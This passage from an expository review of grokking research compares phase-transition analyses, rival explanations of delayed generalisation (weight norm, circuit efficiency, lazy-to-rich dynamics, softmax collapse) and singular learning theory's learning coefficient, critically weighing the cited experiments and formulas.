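The AIC differences come from the fluctuations. For each prime, Bi and colleagues found the fraction at which m varied most between random starts, and recorded the height of this peak. At a continuous transition the height should grow as a power of p, without limit. At a crossover it should level off. They compared a power law with the saturating curve

$$\text{height}\propto 1-e^{-bp}$$

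using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which scores a curve by how badly it fits and how many adjustable numbers it has. Both curves have two, so only the fit matters. If each prime supplied one peak, a difference of 11.4 over 13 primes means that the saturating curve had 2.4 times the squared error of the power law. The difference of 16.8 over six primes means about 16 times.

So the power law clearly fits better than this curve. But this curve is a weak rival, because it can never bend upwards. If the peaks grow faster than in proportion to p, it will fit badly even if they would level off later. A curve such as

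$$\text{height}\propto\frac{p^2}{p^2+1000^2}$$

also levels off, but only once p is well above 1,000. Between p = 53 and p = 397 it grows 49-fold, compared with 56-fold for p² alone. Measurements in this range could hardly distinguish the two. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one simple form of crossover. A fairer comparison would include rivals that bend upwards first, and much larger primes.

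### Is the modulus a size?

A larger block of iron contains more atoms of the same kind, with the same forces between neighbours. Bi and colleagues argue that p is similar to the number of atoms, because increasing it enlarges the task without changing the network, the optimiser or the type of group. Changing the width would instead change the network itself.

But a larger p also means fewer passes through the training set and changes how the size of the task compares with the width of the network. At a training fraction of 40%, there are 1,123 training examples for p = 53 and 63,043 for p = 397. The limit of 40,000 steps, with 512 examples per step, allows over 13,000 passes through the smaller set but only about 320 through the larger one. Some networks with large p may therefore appear unable to generalise only because training stopped too early. A width of 128 is enough to give each of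 113 numbers a direction at right angles to all the others, but not enough for 149 numbers, and the main experiment uses primes both below and above 128.

The limit of infinite p is the greater problem. A network of fixed width can store only so many sums, so for large enough p it could no longer memorise its training set, and there would be no grokking. Bi and colleagues accept that the network's capacity could become the bottleneck far beyond their range. In Rubin and colleagues' theory, the width has to grow as the fourth power of p, so going from p = 53 to p = 397 would require a network about 3,100 times as wide. With the width fixed, increasing p therefore does not lead to an infinite system in which a phase transition could be defined, although varying p is a reasonable way to learn how behaviour changes between 53 and 397.

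Other researchers define the size or the control parameter differently. Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, keeps p at 59, varies the width, and uses the number of weights as the size. Wang treats large entries in the gradient as triggers for simulated avalanches and measures how the largest avalanche grows with the number of weights. The exponent was 1.12 before grokking and 0.92 after it, and it stayed above 1 in networks that never grokked. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, use p as the size, as Bi and colleagues do, but use the training epoch as the control parameter. They merge neighbouring neurons into blocks and use the resulting change in the interactions between neurons to predict how quickly the transition should sharpen as p grows. They predicted an exponent of 1.44 and measured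 1.40.

That agreement is impressive but depends on a loose analogy between epoch and temperature. Experimenters hold temperature fixed while a material settles, but the network is still changing at each epoch. The prediction is also about a chain of neurons, while the measurement varies p, and Chen and colleagues present the link between the two as a hypothesis. They place the critical point at epoch 145, where test accuracy rises fastest, although the fluctuations in their order parameter peaked at epoch 118.

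### Which kind of transition?

Bi and colleagues leave open whether their transition is first-order or continuous. In the main experiment, the lowest value of U approached zero as p increased, which suggested a continuous transition. In the closer look, it became negative for the two largest primes, as it can in a first-order transition. But if the transition were first-order, one would expect the 50 networks near the boundary to split into a group with low m and a group with high m, and they did not.

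This does not count against Rubin and colleagues' theory, because their two phases coexist among the neurons of a single network. If each network has roughly the same share of neurons with waves, all 50 networks will have a similar m and form one group, even though the transition is first-order. Testing the theory would require checking whether individual neurons near the boundary mostly have either strong waves or none.

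### When the language of phases explains

Saying that a network generalised suddenly because it went through a phase transition fails the restatement test if all we know is that its accuracy rose steeply. The claim has more content when it names an order parameter, a control parameter and a size, because it then implies something about networks that nobody has trained yet. Bi and colleagues' main experiment implied that the boundary would be in about the same place for larger primes, and the closer look confirmed this for primes up to 397. That is a success on the what-if test, whether or not the change is a true phase transition.

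Such a result is still like the gas law. It helps to explain why a network trained on 30% of the table fails where one trained on 50% succeeds, but not why the boundary is near 40% rather than 20%. Liu and colleagues' parallelograms explain where the boundary lies for ordinary addition with small numbers, and Rubin and colleagues' function S does the same for the noise level. In both cases the explanation lies in the equations or in the competing terms, and calling the result a phase transition adds nothing to it.

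These accounts also do not explain when an individual run generalises. Nanda and colleagues' five networks would be at the same point on any diagram of training settings, yet they generalised at different times.

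## Rival explanations of the delay in grokking

A theory of the delay must explain why training keeps moving between solutions that fit the training examples equally well, and why it moves so slowly. Researchers have attributed the delay to shrinking weights, competition between two methods inside the network, features that change late, and rounding errors.

### Weights that shrink along a surface

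Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, shows grokking in a model with two weights and a single training example, 1 + 1 = 2. The inputs are ordinary numbers x₁ and x₂, and the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The model adds any two numbers correctly if both weights are 1, but every pair of weights with a sum of 2 fits the example. With weight decay, training lowers

$$(w_1+w_2-2)^2+\lambda\,(w_1^2+w_2^2)$$

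Under gradient flow, the sum and the difference of the weights then change independently:

$$\frac{d(w_1+w_2)}{dt}=-4(w_1+w_2-2)-2\lambda(w_1+w_2),\qquad \frac{d(w_1-w_2)}{dt}=-2\lambda(w_1-w_2)$$

Musat starts from weights of −1 and 1, which move close to 0 and 2 within about one unit of time. The model now fits its training example, but it gives 6 for 5 + 3. The example doesn't constrain the difference between the weights, so only weight decay acts on it. With λ = 0.01, the difference takes 35 units of time to halve. Halving λ doubles that time, and with no weight decay the model would keep giving 6.

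Musat proves that larger networks behave similarly if they train by gradient flow on squared error, have smooth activation functions and enough weights to memorise the data, and already fit it perfectly. The weight settings with zero loss then form a surface, the zero-loss manifold. Near this surface, the gradient of the loss is almost perpendicular to it, so the gradient keeps the weights close to the surface but barely moves them along it. The gradient balances weight decay of strength λ at a distance of order λ from the surface, where the part of the gradient along the surface is only of order λ². When λ is very small, weight decay therefore moves the weights along the surface by the steepest route to a smaller norm (the length of the weight vector).

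To apply this to modular addition, Musat assumes that the second layer of a two-layer network is always the best one for the current first layer. Training then lowers a quantity proportional to

$$\|W_1\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(Y^{\top}(HH^{\top})^{-1}Y\big)$$

where W₁ contains the first-layer weights, H the outputs of the middle neurons on the training examples, and Y the right answers. The second term is the squared norm of the smallest second layer that fits the data. In a simulation modulo 37, with 512 neurons and 70% of the pairs, test accuracy stayed at chance for 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000. The first-layer weights formed circles. Training loss was zero throughout by construction, so slow fitting could not have caused the delay. The simulation used ReLU, which the theorem does not cover, and the formula needs more neurons than training examples.

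If weight decay determines the length of the delay, the delay should be proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the weight decay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports a test of this on a task with p = 97, with ten runs at each strength. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the average time to generalise from 12,700 steps to 2,100, a factor of six rather than the predicted ten. No run generalised at λ = 0.01 or λ = 5.0. The runs at λ = 0.01 may have been too short, since the rule implies a delay of about 127,000 steps there.

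Shrinking weights explain a delay, but not why the smallest weights should be the right ones. The example with inputs 1 and 1 and output 2 also fits the rule "double the first number". If that were the task, shrinking the weights towards 1 and 1 would lead to wrong answers. Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, argue that a smaller norm makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input, so it gets test inputs right if they lie close to training inputs. This makes sense for images, but the closest neighbours of 60 + 80 are pairs such as 60 + 81, which have a different answer.

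### Two circuits in competition

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) suggest why small weights and correct answers go together. They use "circuit" for any mechanism inside a network that turns inputs into scores, and they assume that the network contains one circuit that memorises and one that generalises. Once a circuit gets the training examples right, larger scores lower the loss further, but they require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. The more efficient circuit, which produces the same scores with a smaller weight norm, therefore ends up stronger. If the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network first memorises and later generalises.

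They tested this reasoning in a simple model, where each circuit is a fixed table of scores with an adjustable strength. The strength is a product of two weights, whose starting values control how fast it grows, as in the two-weight linear network. The model grokked when the generalising table was more efficient than the memorising table but learned more slowly. When they made the generalising table less efficient, the test loss never fell, and when both tables learned at the same speed, the delay disappeared.

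A memorising circuit needs extra weight for almost every new example, while a generalising circuit already gets new examples right. So there should be a critical training set size above which the generalising circuit is more efficient.

Varma and colleagues measured efficiency separately, so "efficient" does not just mean "likely to win", and this explanation passes the restatement test. They trained some transformers on random answers, which a network can only memorise, and others on so much data that nearly all of their scores came from the trigonometric method. With more training examples, the memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce the same scores, but the generalising networks did not.

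The theory also predicts that a network that has already generalised should go back to memorising if training continues on a set below the critical size, because memorising is then more efficient. Nobody had reported this effect before, and Varma and colleagues call it ungrokking. They trained transformers on every sum modulo 113 and then on smaller subsets. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero. The boundary was sharp and stayed the same for different strengths of weight decay. This matches the theory, in which the strength of weight decay doesn't affect which circuit is more efficient.

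Their other new phenomenon, semi-grokking, is delayed generalisation to middling accuracy near the critical size. They trained ten networks at each of 20 sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six of the 200 runs clearly ended this way. They acknowledge that the theory does not strictly imply it. In their simple model, a circuit of strength w needs a norm of w^(1/κ)P, where P is higher for less efficient circuits and κ is roughly the number of layers. If the squared norms of the two circuits add, the cost is

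$$w_G^{2/\kappa}P_G^2+w_M^{2/\kappa}P_M^2$$

where G and M stand for generalising and memorising. For a given total strength, mixing the circuits is cheapest only if κ is less than 2. A network with a middle layer has a κ of at least 2, so the model gives little reason to expect a mixture in a transformer.

These training sets contained 12% to 16% of the table, yet many of the networks eventually generalised, some after millions of epochs. Bi and colleagues found a boundary near 40% in runs of at most 40,000 steps, so that boundary may depend partly on training time.

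Varma and colleagues leave open why the generalising circuit develops more slowly. They also say the biggest limitation of their account is its reliance on weight decay, since some networks grok without it.

### Features that change late

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain the delay without weight decay. Training is lazy when the weights w stay so close to their starting values w₀ that the output is nearly a linear function of the change:

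$$f(w,x)\approx f(w_0,x)+\nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

The gradient on the right acts as a fixed set of features, and a lazy network only learns how to combine them. In rich training, the features also change. Multiplying the output by a large number α makes training lazier, because smaller weight changes then produce the same change in output.

Their main example is a regression task whose target is half the square of a hidden combination β·x of D input numbers. Each of the network's N neurons turns its input h into h + εh²/2, and the output is α times their average. When ε is small, the network's initial features suit the task poorly, because its initial response is mostly linear and the target is quadratic. A lazy network needs about D²/(2ε) examples to learn the target, which is 5,000 for D = 100 and ε = 1. A rich network needs far fewer. With a training set between these sizes, the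 network can first fit its examples using the initial features and generalise later, when its weights align with β. This alignment is measured by a matrix M, the average of wᵢwᵢᵀ over the neurons' weight vectors wᵢ, which is like the matrix in Ziyin and colleagues' approximation. At the start M favours no direction, and the test error is lowest when M is ββᵀ/(αε) and the average weight vector is zero.

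The network grokked under plain gradient descent with no weight decay, and its weight norm rose during training. The norm also rose in a network with 100 middle neurons that grokked addition modulo 23. Raising α lengthened the delay, and lowering it removed the delay. Better initial features had a similar effect to lowering α. Kumar and colleagues then copied Nanda and colleagues' transformer, including its weight decay, and eliminated the delay by lowering α to 0.15. The account therefore does well on the what-if test, although it doesn't predict how long a given network will take to grok.

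However, grokking can occur without features being learned late. Musat's model with one example is exactly linear in its weights, so its features never change, yet it groks. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) lists several other models with fixed features that generalise late, and notes that in some of them the time this takes is also inversely proportional to weight decay. Finding that relationship in a network therefore does not show whether its features have changed.

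### When the numbers run out

If networks can grok without weight decay, we need to explain why many of them don't. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, blame the computer's arithmetic. With the softmax written out, the loss on an example with scores z is

$$-\log\frac{e^{z_{\text{right}}}}{\sum_c e^{z_c}}$$

In the usual 32-bit format, adding anything smaller than 2⁻²³ to 1 leaves 1. So if the right answer's score exceeds every other score by more than about 16, the softmax sum equals its largest term, and the computed loss and the gradient for the right answer's score are both exactly zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. With 64-bit numbers, the lead has to reach about 36.

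Scores get this large because, in many networks with L layers, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies all the scores by c^L. Once every training answer is right, scaling up the weights lowers the loss without changing any answer. Prieto and colleagues found that the updates soon pointed largely in this direction, especially in the output layer. They think that this scaling causes the delay, and that collapse ends learning altogether if nothing stops the scaling first.

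They tested the two claims separately. In networks without weight decay, test accuracy stopped improving when collapse set in, which happened later with 64-bit arithmetic. They then replaced the exponentials in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive scores. Networks trained on 40% of the sums modulo 113, which had previously stayed at chance, now grokked without weight decay while their norm increased. To test the cause of the delay, they removed the part of the gradient that lies along the weights:

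$$\nabla_{\!\perp}L=\nabla L-\frac{\theta\cdot\nabla L}{\theta\cdot\theta}\,\theta$$

With this change to plain gradient descent, every step is perpendicular to the weights, as with batch normalisation, so their norm cannot fall. A transformer trained this way reached 100% test accuracy on subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps, without first overfitting.

Collapse can account for the three conflicting results on weight decay from the early experiments. Power and colleagues used half of the division table, and Prieto and colleagues found that with more data a network starts to generalise before collapse sets in. Nanda and colleagues used only 30% of their table, so collapse would set in before the network could generalise. Gromov used squared error, which has no softmax and rises if the scores overshoot their targets.

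However, Prieto and colleagues report that networks with more than one middle layer did not generalise in these squared-error settings. Softmax collapse can't explain that failure. In *Network dynamics-based framework for understanding deep neural networks*, Lin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measure how much noise a network tolerates in its inputs and weights, and conclude that deep and shallow networks grok by distinct mechanisms.

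### Where the accounts conflict

| Change of setting | Norm minimisation | Circuit efficiency | Lazy to rich | Softmax collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weight decay | No movement at zero loss | Needs another pressure towards efficient circuits | Grokking still possible | Learning may stop early |
| Squared-error regression | Applies with weight decay | Not covered | Applies | Cannot occur |
| One middle layer | Applies | Applies if one circuit is more efficient | Applies | Applies with a softmax |
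| Stronger weight decay | Delay falls as 1/λ | Shorter delay, same critical size | No definite prediction | Scaling stops sooner |
| What removes the delay | Starting at the smallest solution | Equal learning speeds | Smaller α or better initial features | Removing the scaling |

These accounts contradict each other if each is taken as a claim about all grokking. Kumar and colleagues' experiments show that grokking does not always require a falling norm, and Musat's linear model shows that it does not always require changing features. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) also proves that a model can grok without weight decay, although regularisation can change the delay or prevent the model from reaching a given test accuracy.

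In networks where multiplying the weights by c multiplies the scores by c^L, the conflict over the norm is smaller than it looks. Producing the same scores with smaller weights is then equivalent to producing larger scores with the same weights, so training can move to a more efficient circuit while the norm stays constant or rises. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li proved that training on the usual loss keeps increasing the margin relative to the norm after the network fits its data, even without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that an effect of this kind may replace weight decay in their account, and Prieto and colleagues argue that softmax collapse stops it early, so the two accounts can both be right.

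Experiments that control the norm directly have not settled its role. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that in networks held at a fixed norm, the delay grew exponentially with the ratio of the norm to a critical value. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) concludes from another norm-control experiment that the immediate cause is a fall in spectral entropy, a measure of how evenly a spectrum is spread. Both could be true if the norm affects the delay through spectral entropy.

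The accounts also explain different things. Circuit efficiency explains why a network ends up generalising with one amount of data but not another. Norm minimisation explains the path the weights take after the training loss reaches zero, and how fast they move along it. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir's *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) connects that path to the lazy-to-rich account. In this description, training first moves quickly to the lazy solution, then slowly reduces the norm of the weights until it reaches the rich one.

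Researchers still disagree about why transformers like Nanda and colleagues' generalise so slowly. Kumar and colleagues attribute the delay to lazy training, while Prieto and colleagues attribute it to the scaling of scores. Each group removed the delay by acting on its proposed cause. But lowering α, as Kumar and colleagues did, also makes the scores smaller, so their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. It would help to measure how quickly the features change when training removes the scaling part of the gradient. Varma and colleagues speculate that Nanda and colleagues' five networks generalised at different times because their random starts selected frequencies that differ in efficiency.

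### Are these explanations worth having?

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, object to treating grokking as an isolated puzzle. They argue that it rarely if ever appears in practice, and that outside small algorithmic tasks researchers have to induce it, for example by greatly enlarging the initial weights. They want researchers to use such phenomena to test broad theories of deep learning rather than invent what they call narrow ad hoc hypotheses.

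To illustrate the danger, they "explain" grokking by counting how many of a network's weights round to prime numbers. In their example, the count tracks test accuracy closely. But the theory gives no reason to think that adding prime weights would improve a network, so a good fit alone is no evidence that it passes the what-if test. They make a similar point about a record of every calculation in training, which predicts the run exactly but provides no general principle.

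Jeffares and van der Schaar judge research mainly by its usefulness, which is different from whether it explains. The argument about Königsberg's bridges explains why the walk is impossible whether or not anyone needs to take it. They anticipate the objection that some research is done purely out of curiosity, and reply that most researchers in this field want their work to be useful eventually. That is a reason to prefer some questions to others, but it doesn't show that an answer to a less useful question fails to explain. Their claim about practice is also open to dispute, since Prieto and colleagues cite reports of grokking in vision and language tasks. Softmax collapse does well by either standard, and Jeffares and van der Schaar themselves count the more stable softmax among the benefits of studying grokking.

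A theory should make predictions beyond the data that suggested it, because someone who already knows the result can adjust a derivation until it gives that result. Tan and Huang, for instance, produce a curve that closely matches the sudden rise in test accuracy, but only after choosing values for four constants. Musat's simulation also reproduces a known effect, but it is better evidence because its equation comes from the network and its training examples.

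A new phenomenon is strong evidence for a theory only if its absence would have counted against the theory. Ungrokking meets this condition, because the network already fits the smaller training set and could have stayed unchanged. With squared error and no weight decay, it would have to stay unchanged, since a network that fits every pair exactly has a zero gradient on any subset. Semi-grokking was just as new, but it is weaker evidence because its absence would also have been consistent with the theory.

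Even ungrokking does not single out circuit efficiency, because norm minimisation also allows it, though Musat did not predict it. Removing examples enlarges the zero-loss surface, and weight decay can then lead the network to a solution with smaller weights that memorises the remaining examples. The experiment therefore supports a pull towards small weights more than it supports two separate circuits. It is better evidence for this pull than Musat's derivation is, but a correct prediction does not by itself explain anything, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it. The derivation explains more about the delay, because it shows why the pull acts only slowly once the network fits its data.

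## The learning coefficient as an invariant of the loss

Circuit efficiency and norm minimisation both compare solutions by the size of their weights, but weights of different sizes can produce the same function. In the two-weight linear network, for example, weights of 1 and 1 give the same output as 10 and 0.1, with about a seventh of the norm. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe built on algebraic geometry, compares solutions by how many nearby weight settings are almost as good. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient λ (not the weight decay strength). λ is invariant under changes of coordinates, whereas a conserved quantity such as w₁² − w₂² stays constant during training.

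### Counting almost equally good weights

Suppose the loss is w₁² + w₂², which is zero only when both weights are zero. The weight settings with a loss below a small tolerance ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε.

Now suppose the loss is w₁²w₂². Apart from a factor of ½, this is the loss of the two-weight linear network when the correct output is always 0, so the network is right whenever either weight is zero. The loss is below ε wherever the product of the weights is smaller than √ε in size. These settings form a cross along the two axes. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area of the cross is

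$$4\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\Big(1+\tfrac12\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\Big)$$

| Tolerance ε | Area for w₁² + w₂² | Area for w₁²w₂² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.22 |

Cutting the tolerance by a factor of 100 shrinks the disc by a factor of 100 but the cross by a factor of only six. Watanabe showed that for any analytic loss (one that equals a power series near each point) the volume follows the same pattern as ε shrinks:

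$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\Big(\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\Big)^{m-1}$$

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is the multiplicity. The disc has λ = 1 and m = 1. The cross has λ = ½, and m = 2 because its two arms meet at the origin. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines λ separately for each solution, so that researchers can compare solutions of one network.

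If all d weights of a network must take particular values, each can be off by about √ε, so V shrinks as ε^(d/2) and λ is d/2. Twice λ is a kind of effective number of weights. When the two-weight network has a positive target slope, its solutions form a smooth curve, and the loss rises only in the direction across the curve. So λ is ½, the same as for a network with a single weight.

Measuring w₁ in units ten times as large would multiply the curvature of the loss in that direction by 100 and divide the area of the disc by ten, but the exponent would still be 1. Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under every smooth and reversible change of coordinates.

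### Why simple solutions should come first

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all possible weights. It raises or lowers the probability of each setting of the weights according to how well that setting predicted the data, which gives the posterior. After n examples, a setting with average loss L has its prior probability multiplied by e^(−nL), up to a common factor. The free energy F of a region of weights is minus the logarithm of the sum of these products over the region, so the region with the lowest free energy has the largest share of the posterior.

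Only weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the best in the region add much to the total. Their volume is roughly proportional to (1/n)^λ, and minus the logarithm of that is λ log n. This gives Watanabe's formula, apart from smaller terms:

$$F\approx nL+\lambda\log n$$

When λ = d/2, it becomes the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for choosing between statistical models, as Jesse Hoogland explains in the essay *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* (2023).

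A simple solution with a loss of 0.10 and λ = 2 has the same free energy as a more accurate one with a loss of 0.08 and λ = 12 when 0.02n = 10 log n, which happens near n = 4,170.

| Examples | F of the simple solution | F of the accurate solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 113.8 | 162.9 |
| 4,170 | 433.7 | 433.6 |
| 10,000 | 1,018.4 | 910.5 |

The posterior odds shift quickly, from about 100 to 1 in favour of the simple solution at 3,900 examples to about 100 to 1 against it at 4,430. Over that range, the learner's predictions change from one rule to the other, although each new example adds only a little evidence.

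This is how the theory explains why simple solutions come first. The penalty for a high λ grows only with the logarithm of n, while the penalty for a high loss grows in proportion to n, so a learner adopts a complicated solution once it has enough data to justify it. If two solutions have the same loss, the learner should favour the one with the lower λ as n grows.

### Pentagons and hexagons

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tests the formula on a network small enough for λ to be calculated exactly. The network is trained to compress six inputs into two numbers and then reconstruct all six. Only one input is nonzero at a time. Each input has three adjustable numbers, a bias and two weights, and the two weights can be drawn as an arrow in a plane. At many of the points where the gradient is zero, the arrows end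 at the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five of the inputs, and a hexagon represents all six.

| Solution | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

The network has 18 parameters. Rotating the hexagon doesn't change the loss, so 17 directions affect it, and the learning coefficient λ is half that number, 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth input's three parameters can also vary without changing the loss, so λ is 1.5 lower.

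The free-energy formula predicted that the posterior would move from pentagons to hexagons near n = 600. Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior, using ten datasets of each size, and saw the switch between 600 and 700. The theory therefore passes the what-if test for the Bayesian learner, because it correctly predicts the effect of changing the amount of data.

They then trained the same network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each gradient from a small random batch of examples. With 1,000 examples, the loss fell in steps, levelling off at the losses of the solutions they had classified. Each time the loss dropped, the estimated λ rose. But they never saw a run go from the pentagon to the hexagon, the one switch they had confirmed in the posterior.

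Chen and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of transition need not be related. Training may never reach a region with higher posterior probability because the region is too far away or lies behind a barrier of high loss. They propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, in which every move from one solution to another during training is matched by the same shift in the posterior at some sample size. Their calculations supported this for most of the transitions they saw in training and were inconclusive for two.

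### Estimating λ

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network. Lau and colleagues estimate it by starting from the trained weights w* and taking many small gradient steps with added noise, while a penalty keeps the weights close to w*. They compare the average loss along the way with the loss at w*:

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss nearby}-L(w^*)\big),\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{\log n}$$

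This works because the noisy steps visit a setting whose loss is ε above the minimum with probability proportional to e^(−nβε). If the volume of such settings grows as ε^λ, the average of nβε is

$$\frac{\int_0^\infty n\beta\varepsilon\;\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta\varepsilon}\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^\infty \varepsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta\varepsilon}\,d\varepsilon}=\lambda$$

The method gave accurate values of the learning coefficient for linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where the correct values are known from theory. Results depend on how the sampling is done. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared several samplers on linear networks and found that those that adapt the step size for each weight did better.

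Away from such test cases, the estimates can be wrong. The true λ is always positive, but Chen and colleagues got negative estimates at some very flat points. They say the estimates were still in the correct order. The formula can give a negative number only if the sampler finds losses lower than the loss at w*, which means w* is not the minimum that the definition requires. This matters for any curve of λ over a training run, because the weights are rarely at a minimum before the end.

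Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, checked the estimator on two other models with known values. For linear networks with a narrow middle layer, the fitted curve was about 13% below the theoretical one. For polynomials of degree d, λ should be about d/2, but the estimates were lower. Two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval, however short, so Lakkapragada's suggestion that limiting the inputs to a short interval makes them the same function can't be right. A likelier reason is that the coefficient of a term such as x⁹⁰⁰ barely affects the loss when x is between −½ and ½, so the sampler can vary it almost freely. The largest polynomials also had more coefficients than the 500 training examples could determine. An estimate of λ therefore partly reflects the amount of data and the sampler's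 settings.

### Stages in the training of transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated λ throughout the training of two small transformers. One had about 3 million weights and learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. They split its training into stages at the points where λ levelled off, then looked for changes in the network within each stage.

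| Steps | Estimated λ | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Rises | Predictions from the current token alone |
| 900 to 6,500 | Rises | Common phrases of three or four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Falls | Attention heads that look at the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Rises | Induction heads, which continue a pattern seen earlier in the text |

They found no significant change in a fifth stage. The other transformer learned to fit straight-line relations from examples in its input. It first ignored the examples, then learned to use them. Later it handled unusually large inputs less well, while its estimated λ fell and many of the weights in its last normalisation layer shrank to zero.

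Finding the stages required no prior knowledge of what the networks would learn, whereas Nanda and colleagues' progress measures depend on knowing the trigonometric method first. Hoogland and colleagues used λ to divide training into stages, but they interpreted the stages with other measurements chosen for that purpose. They leave it to future work to show that changes in λ cause changes in the network, and the 2025 journal version of their paper replaced "Drives" in the title with "and".

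The falls in λ are hard to reconcile with the account in which simple solutions come first and λ only rises. A fall in λ at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say a full theory of these stages is an open problem.

### A fall in λ during grokking

Grokking looks like a natural case for such a fall in λ, because the memorised solution and the general one both fit the training set. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, trained networks of squaring neurons to add modulo 53, from 100 random starts. The estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs climbed, while training accuracy hardly changed. The estimates used only training examples, yet they carried information about the change in test accuracy. In the paper's account, λ indicates which solution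 a posterior would favour, and the path of training determines when the network reaches it.

The evidence for a fall in λ comes from Cullen and colleagues' estimates rather than their algebra. For a network with K middle neurons, they derive a λ of ½K(3p − 1) for the generalising solution and at most ½pK for the memorising one. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, these come to 80,896 and 27,136, which would make the generalising solution more complex. The figures aren't really comparable, because the one for memorising treats the first layer as frozen and leaves out its weights. Cullen and colleagues also point out that a generalising solution with fewer distinct neurons would have a lower λ than their formula gives, but it would need fewer than about 344 of the 1,024 to get below the memorising figure.

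Even there, λ added little information during grokking itself, because the total curvature of the loss, an older and simpler measure, rose and fell with it until the networks had generalised. After that, λ kept falling while the curvature rose.

Lakkapragada tested whether the time a network takes to go from memorising to generalising depends exponentially on how far the free energy drops between the two. Of 500 networks trained on 40% of the sums modulo 53, 168 grokked. Larger drops did go with shorter waits, but the fit was weak. The same test on the type of network Chen and colleagues studied was inconclusive, because even the direction of the relationship depended on how Lakkapragada identified the transitions.

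We have good reason to expect a poor fit. The hypothesis borrows from Arrhenius's law in chemistry, where the speed of a reaction depends on the height of the barrier between the two states, not on the difference between their energies. Diamond has a higher free energy than graphite at room temperature, but the barrier is so high that diamond doesn't turn into graphite at any noticeable rate. Lakkapragada leaves estimating the barrier to future work.

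Musat's two-weight model shows that grokking doesn't require a difference in λ. Its zero-loss solutions lie on a straight line, and every point on the line has λ = ½, including the early solution that gives wrong answers and the later one that gives right answers.

### Low λ and right answers

The theory also has a formula for error on new data. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives a Bayesian learner's expected error as λ/n when n is large and the model can represent the truth. Under these conditions, a lower λ means better generalisation.

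In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse replies that the puzzle is why networks generalise from limited data, when many functions fit the training set equally well. He sees no mystery in generalisation from unlimited data. He also denies that a low λ has to mean a simple function. An example is a model with one weight w and output (1 − w²)x². If the correct output is x², the loss near w = 0 grows as w⁴, which gives λ = ¼. If the correct output is always 0, the loss near w = 1 grows as (w − 1)², which gives λ = ½, so by this measure x² is simpler than 0.

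Daniel Murfet, one of Chen's colleagues, answered that λ measures how complex a function is for a particular model to represent, and was never meant to measure the simplicity of the function in itself. That is a fair reply, but it implies that something else has to connect a low λ with right answers on unseen data. Skalse thinks the connection probably does hold for neural networks because of how they map weights to functions, and that this mapping would then be the explanation.

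### From a posterior to a training run

Watanabe's theorem describes how a posterior behaves as the number of examples grows. In training, the number of examples is usually fixed and the weights follow a single path through time. *Math for AI safety* acknowledges that the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) calls the theory's relation to stages of SGD training conjectural. Hoogland names this gap as his biggest source of doubt in his essay.

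One reply is that SGD and Bayesian sampling are more alike than they look. *Math for AI safety* cites Khan and Rue, who derive SGD and many other training methods as approximations to a single Bayesian rule. Skalse, despite his other criticisms, accepts that gradient descent gives results similar to Bayesian sampling. Lau and colleagues also found that when they trained an image network by SGD with larger steps, smaller batches or more momentum, its estimated λ was lower and its test accuracy higher, although the training loss was close to zero in most runs.

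But training runs with similar end points don't necessarily pass through the same stages at corresponding times. The two-weight network took twice as long to learn half its target slope when it started a thousand times closer to zero. Both runs had the same loss function and therefore the same learning coefficients, so λ cannot explain the difference.

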